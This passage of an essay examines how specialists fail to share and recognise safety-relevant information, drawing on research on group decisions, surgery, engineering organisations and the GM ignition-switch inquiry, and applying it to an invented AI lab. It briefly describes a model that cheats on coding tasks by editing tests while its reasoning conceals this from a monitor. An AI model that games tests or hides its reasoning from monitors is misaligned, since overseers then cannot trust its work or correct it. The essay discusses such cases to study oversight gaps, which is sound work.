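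In 2006 Collins tried to pass as a gravitational-wave physicist. A physicist in the field set seven questions, which Collins and a real gravitational-wave physicist answered by email. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Collins (2016) recalls in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* that seven could not tell which set was his and two picked him as the real physicist. The identification ratio is (0 − 2)/9, or about −0.22, but the negative sign means little because only two judges were willing to guess.

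He tried again in 2015, after several years of much less contact with the field. This time there were eight questions, more people answered them, and markers gave each answer 1 to 4 points, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
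| Astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their own level and well above the astronomers, who scored only slightly higher than the social scientists. The last column, which matters at least as much for an organisation, shows that markers with no background in the subject gave everyone nearly the same score. A manager who knows nothing about a field may therefore be unable to tell which of two confident employees understands it.

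Collins's knowledge was also out of date. He marked the other answers himself, and he thought the physicists were wrong on one question, which was partly about why anyone would build a detector underground. Collins was thinking of wind, which changes the density of the air and so slightly changes its gravitational pull. That had been the accepted worry ten years earlier, but the physicists had since concluded that the effect was small and that ripples in the ground mattered more. He reckoned he could fix such gaps with a few phone calls, but losing touch with the physicists themselves was harder to repair. When they first saw a gravitational wave in September 2015, he saved 104 emails from two days of discussion. The emails came from 45 people, of whom he roughly knew 20. A few years earlier he would have known perhaps 40. He could not judge how seriously to take what the others wrote. A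 safety specialist who had lost touch with the model builders would have the same trouble judging their warnings.

### What a test of talk leaves out

Passing the imitation game is weak evidence that someone would spot a fault, because a person who knows the field chooses the questions. An alignment researcher could probably give an excellent answer to "What might go wrong if the grader reads the model's reasoning?", but whoever thought to ask it has already found the problem. A real fault may also lie in code or data that never comes up in conversation. For the test on Collins, the organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style.

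Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of a book by Collins and Evans, objects to the ban on mathematics. Collins and Evans had argued that many physicists do not need mathematics in their work, so the reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said it was central to his. The reviewer also thinks that a physicist from another field would referee a technical paper better than a sociologist who could pass the game, because the physicist has handled data and instruments. Collins and Evans hold that refereeing depends on interactional expertise. The neighbouring physicists' poor marks in 2015 seem to support them, but a referee has the paper to hand and time to check the calculations. A physicist who cannot answer eight questions about another field could still be good at finding an error in a derivation.

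Collins's marking is closer to what a lab needs, because he was judging other people's work. He mostly agreed with the specialists about whose answers were good, but he also rejected some correct answers, and in a lab those rejections would be false alarms.

A lab could test fault-finding directly by planting known faults in some training set-ups, leaving others sound, and asking staff to flag the bad ones. Arsal and colleagues used a measure that would suit this, called d′ ("d-prime"), which comes from research on how well people detect faint signals:

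d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A reviewer who flags 80% of the faulty set-ups and 20% of the sound ones scores 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. A reviewer who flags 80% of both kinds catches just as many faults but scores 0, because they can't tell the two apart.

### What groups fail to mention

People who would understand a danger still have to hear the relevant facts. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, which are decisions where all the facts together favour one option but each person's share of them favours another. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full set of facts. When every member had read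 all the facts, 83% of groups chose that candidate. When each member had read only some of the candidate's good points, but the group had all of them between them, about 18% did. The students could have pooled the facts by talking, but they mostly discussed what they all already knew.

Stasser's explanation needs no laziness or ill will. Suppose that each person who knows a fact has a probability *p* of mentioning it, independently of the others. If *n* people know it, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that it comes up is

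1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability *p* = 0.3, independently of the others, a fact known to four people comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76, and a fact known to one person with probability 0.3. If four more people join who know only the shared facts, a shared fact comes up with probability 0.94, while an unshared fact stays at 0.3. So a bigger safety review may just produce more talk about the falling alarm rate that everyone has seen on the charts. In reality, people's contributions are not independent, and a junior employee may have a much lower *p* than a senior one, but the gap is well established. Stasser, Taylor and Hanna (1989), in *Information Sampling in Structured and Unstructured Discussions of Three- and Six-Person Groups*, found that groups discussed 46% of the shared facts and 18% of the unshared ones.

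Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. Groups that brought out more of their unshared facts made better decisions. Whether groups talked face to face or by computer did not affect how much unshared information they brought out or how well they decided, which is some reason to doubt that a new chat channel would help a lab much.

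Groups seem to do better when everyone knows who is expert in what. In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange during Discussion* (1995), Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum gave groups of three a murder mystery in which each member had extra clues about one suspect. Telling members privately that they knew more about a particular suspect did little. When the researchers told the whole group who knew most about each suspect, more of the unshared clues came out and more groups named the right culprit, because members knew whom to ask and whose information to take seriously. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) found in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that groups whose members began with different preferences also did better than groups that agreed at the start, even if nobody initially favoured the right option.

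Sharing all the facts is not always enough, though. In *Preference-Consistent Evaluation of Information in the Hidden Profile Paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave individuals all the facts and found that many still stuck with the option that their first, partial set had favoured. Anyone could also understand the clues in these experiments on hearing them, whereas in the invented lab, the engineer might say at a meeting that the grader now receives the model's reasoning, and everyone might nod and move on. Hidden-profile research explains why she might never mention it, but the evidence on interactional expertise is more relevant to whether anyone would recognise what it meant.

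### Briefings and checklists in operating theatres

Surgery offers evidence on whether getting different professions to talk to each other improves results that matter. Surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses see different parts of an operation, much as a lab's teams see different parts of a model. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily et al., 2010) examines a programme in US Veterans Health Administration hospitals. Each hospital prepared for about two months, then held a day of joint training. Staff learned to challenge each other over safety risks and to hold checklist-guided briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards. Coaches followed up with quarterly interviews for a year.

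Deaths fell by 18% in the 74 hospitals that had the training and by 7% in the 34 that had not yet had it. The study was not randomised, and the trained hospitals started with a higher death rate, at 17 per 1,000 operations a year against 15. Both groups ended at 14, so the trained hospitals may partly have been recovering from an unusually bad period. But when the researchers compared hospitals matched on their characteristics, deaths fell about 50% more in the trained ones. Each further quarter in the programme was also associated with about 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations, which recovery alone would not obviously produce.

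Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist, and they reported using it almost every time. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after, covering more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

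The obvious explanation is that Ontario's hospitals filled in the checklist without having the conversations it called for. A nurse can tick the box for a team briefing while the surgeon is still washing, and the hospital's records will still show full compliance. Lucian Leape, a leading researcher on patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the study that the hospitals had probably not really used the checklist. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reported much better results from an earlier trial in eight hospitals around the world, where deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after local teams introduced a checklist with training.

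The Ontario and veterans' hospital results differ less than they seem to. The Ontario result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the 7% fall in the untrained veterans' hospitals would have happened anyway, the training accounts for a further fall of about 12% (0.82/0.93 ≈ 0.88), which is well inside that range. Three months may also be too short for a habit to form. The evidence that paper compliance has no effect is therefore weaker than the evidence that compliance figures are a poor measure of whether people are talking.

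That is still a useful warning for a lab that introduces a form for grader changes. The lab would learn little from the share of engineers who fill it in. It would be better to count how often somebody read a form and then rang the engineer. If the veterans' programme saved lives, the reason could have been either better understanding or greater authority, because the programme gave staff more to talk about and also permission to challenge the surgeon.

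### Teams of AI agents and a named safety lead

People may also fail to act because they assume that somebody else will, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) had students listen over an intercom to a fellow student who seemed to be having a seizure. Among those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the victim's microphone cut out, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

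Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the same effect in AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through a task on their own. They compared single agents with teams on several jobs. One was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the program sent the other 73 home at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

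In the basic team, a project-manager agent split the work into eight parts and gave each part to a coder agent. The coders could not message each other. The researchers ran most arrangements about 30 times on each of five Claude models. The figures below are percentage-point gains over the basic team in the share of sepsis cases caught.

| Arrangement | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
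|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 59.5 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Team with group chat | 54.2 | 15.9 | −2.8 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Team with a named safety lead | 78.9 | 23.1 | 37.6 | 15.9 | −0.6 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 53.5 | 15.8 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| Team with both lead and specification | 84.2 | 29.0 | 36.1 | 19.1 | 10.9 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change anyone's code. The project manager wrote the specification and gave it to every coder before the work began. Across the five models, the lead raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points, the specification by 15 and the two together by 32.

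To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the whole program on real data, noticed that patients were missing, and tried to fix the problem. These behaviours accounted for 76% of the lead's benefit but only 6% of the specification's. The specification seems to have worked by making the coders more cautious from the start. These percentages are only suggestive, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours.

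Group chat helped Mythos Preview a lot but did not help Opus 4.6. A plausible reason is that a chat lets agents report failures but gives none of them the job of looking for failures, and a coder that has tested only its own part has nothing to report. Critique by the project manager, dedicated reviewers or fellow coders did not reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. They were approving one part at a time, which may have kept their attention on individual parts. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible did not work, and neither did requiring coders to escalate concerns to the project manager. A lab that tells all its staff that safety is everyone's job and gives them a channel for concerns has roughly these arrangements.

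The results were less consistent on other tasks. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the basic team scored 3 to 17 points below the single agent. Adding only a safety lead raised the score by an average of 1.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance, while adding both the lead and the specification raised it by 8.5. Agents on the basic team noticed harm in about 7% of runs on the news task, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. On a third task, writing consulting proposals, adding an ethics lead from outside the chain of command was enough to bring teams of Opus 4.1 agents above the single agent's ethics score.

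The scores are also an imperfect measure of how well a team catches mistakes. A program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, so a team can raise its safety score without finding any faults, just by making the program treat more patients.

All nine agents in a team ran on the same model, and a single agent running on that model usually did better. Specialists failing to understand one another therefore doesn't explain the teams' failures, so this is some of the cleaner evidence that dividing responsibility can by itself cause missed problems. But the subjects were AI agents, and applying the result to human teams is an analogy. Srinivasan and colleagues made an agent the safety lead by changing its instructions, and the other agents had no careers or deadlines to protect when the lead rewrote their code. A human safety lead would need colleagues to accept that authority,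 even just before a launch.

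## Field studies of engineers from different trades

In an experiment, the researcher decides who knows what, and the result doesn't affect the participants' careers. Engineers who spend years developing a product have their own managers, budgets and habits, and usually nobody can list all the facts they ought to share. Some researchers have spent months in these engineers' workplaces, watching how misunderstandings arise and clear up. This gives better evidence about understanding than the other main approach, which is to compare which parts of a product affect each other with which teams talk to each other, and then look for faults where teams with connected parts didn't talk. That comparison gives better evidence about how much the gaps in communication matter.

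### A machine, a clay model and a shared website

Beth Bechky spent a year at a company that built machines for semiconductor factories, and described the company in *Sharing Meaning Across Occupational Communities* (2003). Engineers designed each machine, technicians built the prototype, and assemblers built the machines that went to customers. Bechky traced the groups' misunderstandings to differences in their language, in where they worked and in how they thought of the product. The engineers knew a machine largely through their drawings, while the assemblers knew it as a physical object that had to be assembled in a certain order.

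When assemblers asked about a drawing, engineers naturally explained the drawing, but this often didn't help because the assemblers had trouble connecting it with the physical object on the floor. The groups did better when they went to the machine or fetched the part, so that one person could show the other what the words referred to. Bechky calls this a tangible definition. At best, people also learned why the other group saw the problem as it did.

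Staff at an AI lab can look at particular cases together, even though they have no machine to walk over to. The engineer and the alignment researcher in the invented example could open two attempts at the same coding task, in both of which the model cheats by editing the tests. The model's reasoning mentions the cheating in the first attempt but not in the second. If the grader gives the second attempt a higher score, the engineer can see the danger without first learning what the researcher means by "optimisation pressure".

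Bechky's fieldwork also shows why understanding is hard to separate from authority. In *Object Lessons*, a companion article from the same year, she argued that control over drawings and machines helped determine which group had the right to do which work. Moving a discussion from the drawing to the machine could therefore change whose opinion counted as well as what people understood. Bechky and Chung (2017) compared equipment manufacturing with film sets and likewise argued that explaining how trades coordinate their work requires looking at who controls it.

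Paul Carlile's distinction between boundaries of vocabulary, meaning and interest, described earlier, came from similar fieldwork. For *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries* (2002), he watched four departments of one manufacturer: sales, design engineering, manufacturing engineering and production. He found that people's knowledge was tied to their own department's problems and built into its tools. A drawing or prototype helped when people from two departments could use it to show what problems a change would cause each of them, and could alter it as they talked.

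*Transferring, translating, and transforming* (Carlile, 2004) describes a car company where the groups responsible for styling, engines, climate control and safety had long used a clay model to settle a vehicle's shape. The model was adequate while each new car resembled the last one. It became inadequate once several groups had new requirements at the same time, because clay shows the outside of a car and gives little idea of the heat under the bonnet or the forces in a crash. People went on using it because it had always worked and they had no other common way to describe the problem. The company was developing a simulation tool that would let the groups see the consequences of each other's choices earlier.

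The clay model is a useful comparison for a lab's shared measurements. After the engineer changed the grader, the monitor's alarm count meant something different, but the chart looked the same and everybody still knew how to read it.

Other companies manage with much less mutual understanding. Kellogg, Orlikowski and Yates (2006) used Galison's idea of a trading zone to study an interactive marketing firm, where people from client services, project management, design and technology quickly built websites and campaigns together. Staff posted unfinished work where others could see it, put it into formats that everyone recognised, such as slides and project plans, and reused and revised each other's work. A programmer could adjust to a design change without knowing why the designer had made it.

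This let the firm adapt quickly, but people misread each other's posts and had to redo work. They put speed before quality, played down their differences, lost track of what the material meant, and still fought over who had the right to decide what. A marketing firm can usually fix a misunderstanding in next week's version of the website. If a lab posted every grader change to a shared channel, it would get some of the same visibility, and an alignment researcher might spot the dangerous one. But it would be a four-line change among hundreds, in a format that made them all look alike.

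Each of these researchers observed one or two workplaces and relied heavily on their own interpretation of events. They give good reasons to believe that specialists can misunderstand each other while using the same document, and that working through a concrete case together can help. None of them counted the faults that better understanding prevented.

### How to find the conversations that are missing

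To count missing conversations, researchers make one table of which parts affect each other and another of which teams talk, then compare the two. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs among *n* groups, so an AI lab with four groups would have 4 × 3/2 = 6 pairs.

| Pair | Does the work of one directly affect the other? | Regular contact? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and alignment | Yes: graders shape the reasoning that alignment staff read | No | Gap |
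| Capabilities and security | Yes: training code runs in sandboxes | Yes | Match |
| Capabilities and policy | No: test results go through alignment staff | No | Nothing to discuss |
| Alignment and security | Yes: monitoring needs logs that security staff control | No | Gap |
| Alignment and policy | Yes: evaluations go into risk reports | Yes | Match |
| Security and policy | Yes: risk reports describe security controls | Yes | Match |

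The three regular contacts each match one of the five dependencies, which leaves two dependencies (40%) that nobody discusses. A manager who looked only at the contacts would see nothing wrong, because all three meetings have a good reason to exist.

The method counts only dependencies that somebody knows about, so a lab can look better organised because it understands less. If nobody at the lab had realised that graders shape the model's reasoning, the entry in the first row would be "No". The lab would then have four known dependencies, one of them undiscussed, and its share of undiscussed dependencies would fall from 40% to 25%.

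### The gaps in a jet engine

Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004), in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, applied the method to the PW4098, a large aircraft engine made by Pratt & Whitney, where Rowles worked. Company experts divided the engine into 54 components and recorded every case in which one component needed another in order to work, because the two had to fit together or because force, material, energy or a signal passed between them. Each component had its own design team. The researchers then asked key team members whom they had gone to for technical information during detailed design.

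There were 54 × 53 = 2,862 possible links, with each direction counted separately. The experts identified 569 dependencies, and 220 of them (39%) had no matching contact between the teams. Dependencies and contacts agreed for 90% of possible links, mostly because teams with unrelated components weren't talking.

The 54 teams belonged to eight groups, one for each major system of the engine, such as the fan or the low-pressure turbine. Six systems were modular, meaning they connected mainly to a few neighbours. The other two, which included the external pipes and controls, ran through the whole engine. Sosa and colleagues give the share of dependencies with a matching contact in each case, from which readers can calculate the number of gaps.

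| Where the dependency lay | Dependencies | With a matching contact | Gaps (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between components in the same group | 231 | 81% | 44 |
| Across groups, with at least one system that ran through the engine | 228 | 54% | 105 |
| Across groups, between two modular systems | 110 | 36% | 70 |

About four-fifths of the gaps therefore lay between groups, where there was much less contact than within them. When engineers did talk to someone in another group, they usually had a reason. Only about 13% of the possible links between groups were dependencies, yet 75% of the contacts between groups matched one. After allowing for the way both dependencies and contacts cluster within groups, Sosa and colleagues found that contacts followed dependencies more closely across groups than within them.

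The figure for modular systems is low even though companies often divide a product into modules so that teams can work separately. Engineers told the researchers that they found systems running through the whole engine easier to deal with, because these tended to affect several aspects of their design and so were harder to forget. But the evidence for a separate effect of modularity is weaker than the table suggests, because the effect was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.13) in the model that also allowed for components that affected each other through a third one.

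#### Important dependencies that looked unimportant

Sosa and colleagues rated each dependency as strong or weak, according to how many kinds of connection it involved and how much they mattered. Overall, 72% of strong dependencies had a matching contact, compared with 53% of weak ones. Between groups, the figures were 54% and 45%, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

In interviews afterwards, engineers said they had not planned for many strong dependencies on other groups' components because those dependencies had looked weak to them. This is fairly direct evidence that they failed to recognise a problem, rather than recognising it and lacking the time or authority to act. However, it relies on their memories, and people are more comfortable saying they underestimated a problem than saying they ignored it.

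Pratt & Whitney had tried to prevent such gaps with a shared document that listed the requirements for each component and that teams were supposed to update regularly. It worked as intended in one case, when a turbine team realised that a test planned for the fan would send high loads through the whole engine and arranged to meet the fan team. In two other cases, teams kept to the requirements as written and saw no need to meet. If they had met, they would have discovered loads passing between their components that the document did not mention. Nobody checked these loads, and they caused problems later, although a record of compliance would have shown nothing wrong, as with Ontario's surgical checklists.

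Most gaps did little harm. When teams failed to discuss a weak dependency, the engine usually lost very little performance or durability, although even a small loss could become expensive over an engine's life of 25 to 30 years. By the published percentages, about 53 strong dependencies between groups went undiscussed. Sosa and colleagues trace major setbacks to two of them. One led to excessive loads that badly damaged parts in early tests, so the company had to redesign components and rebuild test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical component and was discovered only after the first engines had entered service, so it cost much more to fix.

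Teams without direct contact could still have the information they needed. Teams in the same group often heard about each other's changes from a third team that dealt with both. Some dependencies had also stayed the same from the earlier engine on which the PW4098 was based, so they may have needed no discussion. Pratt & Whitney had six other teams whose job was to make the engine work as a whole, and they talked to nearly everybody, but the researchers found no significant evidence that the component teams used them as go-betweens. Similarly, little information might pass between groups through a lab's central safety team, even if that team knows everyone.

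The comparison also showed 74 contacts that matched no dependency on the experts' list. In some of these, engineers used their experience of earlier engines to investigate loads or temperatures that nobody had documented. A manager trying to cut down on meetings might have cancelled these conversations. Pratt & Whitney used the results to assign some critical dependencies in its next engine to particular teams, two of them new. Sosa and colleagues do not report whether that engine had fewer problems.

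### Do the gaps go with faults?

Measuring how strongly missing contact is related to faults in general takes more than two setbacks in one engine. In *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*, Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2010) studied a large car manufacturer and used warranty repairs to measure quality. They also needed to know which engineers had talked to each other up to five years earlier. Hopp told Reliable Plant that many of the engineers had since moved on and that the company thought it too intrusive to hand over email and phone records. The researchers instead worked out who had been in contact from engineering change orders, the records that engineers file when they design or alter a part.

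Their measure, the coordination deficit, is the amount by which a subsystem's technical connections exceed the connections among the engineers who work on it. Subsystems with larger deficits had more warranty repairs. For cars of the 2006 model year, the statistical model had the form

expected warranty incidents = 2.44 × coordination deficit + other factors

The other factors included the previous record of repairs, the number of engineers and the share of new parts. The deficit had a standard deviation of 0.068, so a subsystem one standard deviation worse than another would have about 2.44 × 0.068 ≈ 0.17 more incidents, or about 4% of the average of 4.5. Going from the smallest deficit in the data to the largest would add about 0.7 incidents, or 16% of the average. The estimate of 2.44 has considerable uncertainty, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 4.2.

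Hopp told Reliable Plant that inadequate communication accounted for roughly 20% of design problems, about as many as engineers' individual mistakes. Managers had told the researchers that about 40% of quality problems came from design and the rest from manufacturing. By these figures, poor communication accounts for about 8% of all quality problems. That is worth fixing in a product that sells in large numbers, but most problems would have other causes.

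The car study also found that repairs were most common in subsystems with a middling number of connections to the rest of the car. Hopp's explanation is that everybody knows the most complex systems will be difficult and gives them plenty of attention, while the simplest need little coordination, so the ones in between get overlooked. In a lab, the start of a large training run may get a great deal of scrutiny from several groups, and fixing a typo needs none. A change to a grader's settings is probably somewhere in the middle, so it may be a good place to look for missed problems.

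#### Predicting failures in Windows Vista

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) asked whether a company's structure could predict which parts of its software would fail. They recorded failures in 3,404 Windows Vista binaries (compiled program files), with more than 50 million lines of code in total, during the first six months after release. For each binary they calculated eight measures from Microsoft's staff records and edit history, including how many engineers had edited it, how many of those had since left, and the lowest level of the hierarchy at which one manager's staff had made more than 75% of the edits.

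The researchers compared the resulting model with five others based on more traditional measures. Precision is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of changes to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
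| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code that tests covered | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The researchers built the organisational model on a random two-thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest. They did this 50 times and the model remained about as accurate, so it was not merely fitting chance patterns in the data. Staff records predicted failures better than the bugs people had already found.

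None of the eight measures records whether anybody talked, so they cannot show that poor communication caused the failures. Nagappan and colleagues reasonably argue that a binary with many editors needs more coordination, but they did not observe that coordination. One of their organisational measures is the number of times people edited the binary, which the model based on code changes also uses. The comparison between organisation and code is therefore less clear-cut than the labels in the table imply.

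A more general problem is that hard parts of a product may attract many engineers and also fail more often. Suppose a company has 100 hard binaries, of which 40% fail, and 100 easy ones, of which 10% fail, however many teams work on them. Managers put several teams on 80 of the hard binaries and 20 of the easy ones, and one team on each of the rest. Of the 100 binaries with several teams, 34% will fail (32 hard and 2 easy), compared with 16% of the 100 with one team (8 hard and 8 easy). The number of teams would predict failure well, even though reorganising the teams would not prevent any failures.

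This objection is weaker against Gokpinar and colleagues, who allowed for earlier repairs and several other signs of difficulty, but it still partly applies. In the 2006 data, subsystems with larger deficits also tended to have more connections to the rest of the car (a correlation of 0.52), and the model that produced the figure of 2.44 did not separately allow for the number of connections. Some of the apparent effect of poor coordination may therefore come from working on a heavily connected part.

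Results from one company may not carry over to others. Bird and colleagues found that Windows binaries without a clear owner were more prone to defects, but Foucault and colleagues' later work on open-source software raised doubts about whether ownership matters in general. The best test would be to introduce new contacts in randomly chosen parts of a company, then compare the number of faults there with the number in the other parts. The car manufacturer started using an online organisation chart to help engineers find the right person to talk to, but Hopp had yet to study whether it worked.

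Even a perfect experiment on contact would not show what people had understood. The engineer and the alignment researcher might meet every Tuesday to divide up computing time and never discuss the grader, yet their row in the matrix would change from "Gap" to "Match". Studies of contact can identify pairs of people who had no chance to recognise a problem together. Learning what happens when people do have the chance requires observation like Bechky's, or at least interviews like those at Pratt & Whitney.

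### Why old channels miss new problems

People who had no reason to talk to each other last year may need to today. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, distinguish knowledge of a product's components from "architectural knowledge" of how the components work together. A company that makes ceiling fans knows about blades and motors, and it also knows how the two affect each other, though it may never have written this down. The motor designers and the blade designers report to the same supervisor and meet weekly because the company once learned that they needed to.

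Henderson and Clark describe three ways a company stores this knowledge without anyone noticing. Its communication channels connect people whose work has affected each other's in the past. Its employees use information filters to decide what they can ignore, so the designers of a fan's controls ask about the motor's power but not what it is made of. Their problem-solving strategies start with solutions that worked before. All three save a lot of time while the product stays much the same.

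Trouble comes with what they call an architectural innovation, which links familiar components in a new way. If the company decides to make a small portable fan, it can still use what its experts know about blades and motors. But the size of the motor and the weight of the housing now matter in ways they didn't for a ceiling fan. A completely new technology, such as air conditioning, would make it obvious that the company had something to learn. With the portable fan, the blade and motor designers keep meeting every week and may not realize they are discussing the wrong things until the product fails.

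In the 1970s, engineers at one carmaker used their usual methods to design a bonnet in a stronger, thinner steel. In tests, the engine's vibrations made the bonnet shake. The methods had always worked with ordinary steel, but nobody knew quite why, so nobody could have said in advance that they depended on the type of steel.

An AI lab may go through a similar change when it starts to monitor a model's reasoning for signs of cheating. The model, the grader and the written reasoning already existed, but an engineer who tidied up the reasoning used to affect only the cost and readability of the output. Now she also affects a safety instrument that belongs to another team. If the lab's rules for reviewing grader changes are older than the monitor, her change will go to a colleague on her own team, as in the invented example.

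Henderson and Clark's main evidence comes from makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. They interviewed more than a hundred people and collected data on every product development project in the industry between 1962 and 1986. Four times, the industry adopted a new arrangement of mostly the same components, and each time a newcomer took the lead. Early machines, called contact aligners, pressed a patterned mask against the wafer, which could damage both. A proximity aligner holds the mask a tiny distance away. Its components are nearly the same, but the mechanism that sets the gap has to be far more precise, and its precision affects the rest of the machine.

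Kasper Instruments, a leading maker of contact aligners, also built an early proximity aligner with a gap-setting mechanism much like the one in its older machines. When customers complained that the new machine was inaccurate, Kasper's engineers blamed mistakes in the customers' processing, which had often been the cause with contact aligners. They also examined the successful proximity aligner made by Canon, a newcomer, and judged it to be a copy of their own. Despite their expertise and a strong commercial reason to find the fault, they missed the redesigned mechanism that made Canon's machine work.

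Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of the effect, so their work can't show how often established companies adapt successfully. They also reconstructed much of the history from interviews, some conducted many years after the events. But Kasper's engineers received the warnings and took them for a familiar kind of problem, so a lack of motive doesn't easily explain that case.

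## Accident investigations in spaceflight, cars and aviation

Kasper lost customers because its engineers mistook a new fault for a familiar one. Engineers at General Motors (GM) made a similar mistake with an ignition switch, and people died. Inquiries into fatal accidents are useful evidence on such mistakes because investigators can demand documents and testimony that a visiting researcher would never get. The inquiries into GM's switch, the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia all found that somebody had information that could have prevented the deaths. Sometimes nobody recognised what the information meant, and sometimes somebody did but could not get the concern to a person with authority or could not persuade that person to act.

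### An ignition switch and an airbag

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and some of GM's other small cars turned too easily. During a GM track test in 2004, a driver's knee brushed the key fob and the engine cut out, according to CBS News' *Engineer's "switch from hell" began GM recall woes*. A knock like this could move the key from Run to Accessory, which cut the engine, power steering and power brakes. It also disabled the airbags, which GM had designed not to go off in parked cars, so a driver whose car stalled at speed and then hit a tree had no airbag. GM counted at least 13 deaths, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124.

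GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken 11 years to act. His investigation drew on more than 350 interviews and 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. He found that the engineers who investigated the stalls in 2004 and 2005 knew that the key moved and the engine died, but did not know that the airbags would fail. They therefore treated the stalls as a matter of "customer convenience", meaning "something annoying but not particularly problematic", according to the report as quoted by GM Authority (2014). Committees weighed each proposed repair against its cost, as they would for a defect that did not affect safety, and in 2005 GM closed the matter because no repair had an acceptable business case.

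People noticed the Cobalt's stalls many times without recognising the danger. According to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, a manager responsible for the car's quality had the car stall while he was driving it, and he too thought it an inconvenience. Everyone understood the word "stall", but only someone who also knew how other GM engineers had designed the airbag system would have realised that the driver had lost airbag protection. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of missing knowledge across specialisms.

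In 2007, Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash, reported that the key had apparently slipped to Accessory and connected this to the front airbags' failure to deploy. GM had a copy of his report, but its engineers took years to reach the same conclusion. Young was not a specialist in switches or airbags, but he started from a wreck in which both facts were visible. Bechky's engineers and assemblers similarly did better when they went to the machine.

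GM's records then misled the people looking for the cause. A standardised record can be worse than none if it is wrong and its readers trust it. The engineer responsible for the switch had approved a stronger version without changing its part number, and the investigators did not learn of this until 2013, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's file on the findings. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* reports that they could see that later cars behaved better but not why, and that they never compared an old switch with a new one. An expert working for a dead driver's family eventually made that comparison.

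In a speech reprinted as Pro Rhetoric's *A Fundamental Failure*, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told staff that the investigators had found no evidence of any employee trading safety against cost. GM had commissioned the inquiry, so the finding deserves some caution. Valukas also described a widespread sense that somebody else was responsible, and GM dismissed 15 people for misconduct or failure to act, as reported in Fortune's *GM fires 15 workers following internal recall probe* (2014). Poor understanding is a good explanation of the early years but not of the last two, because GM admitted in a 2015 settlement with prosecutors that it had failed to disclose the defect to its regulator from the spring of 2012 until February 2014.

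### The software that outgrew its description

GM's engineers lacked a fact that had been true from the start, whereas in the Boeing case people had learned a fact that later changed. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor.

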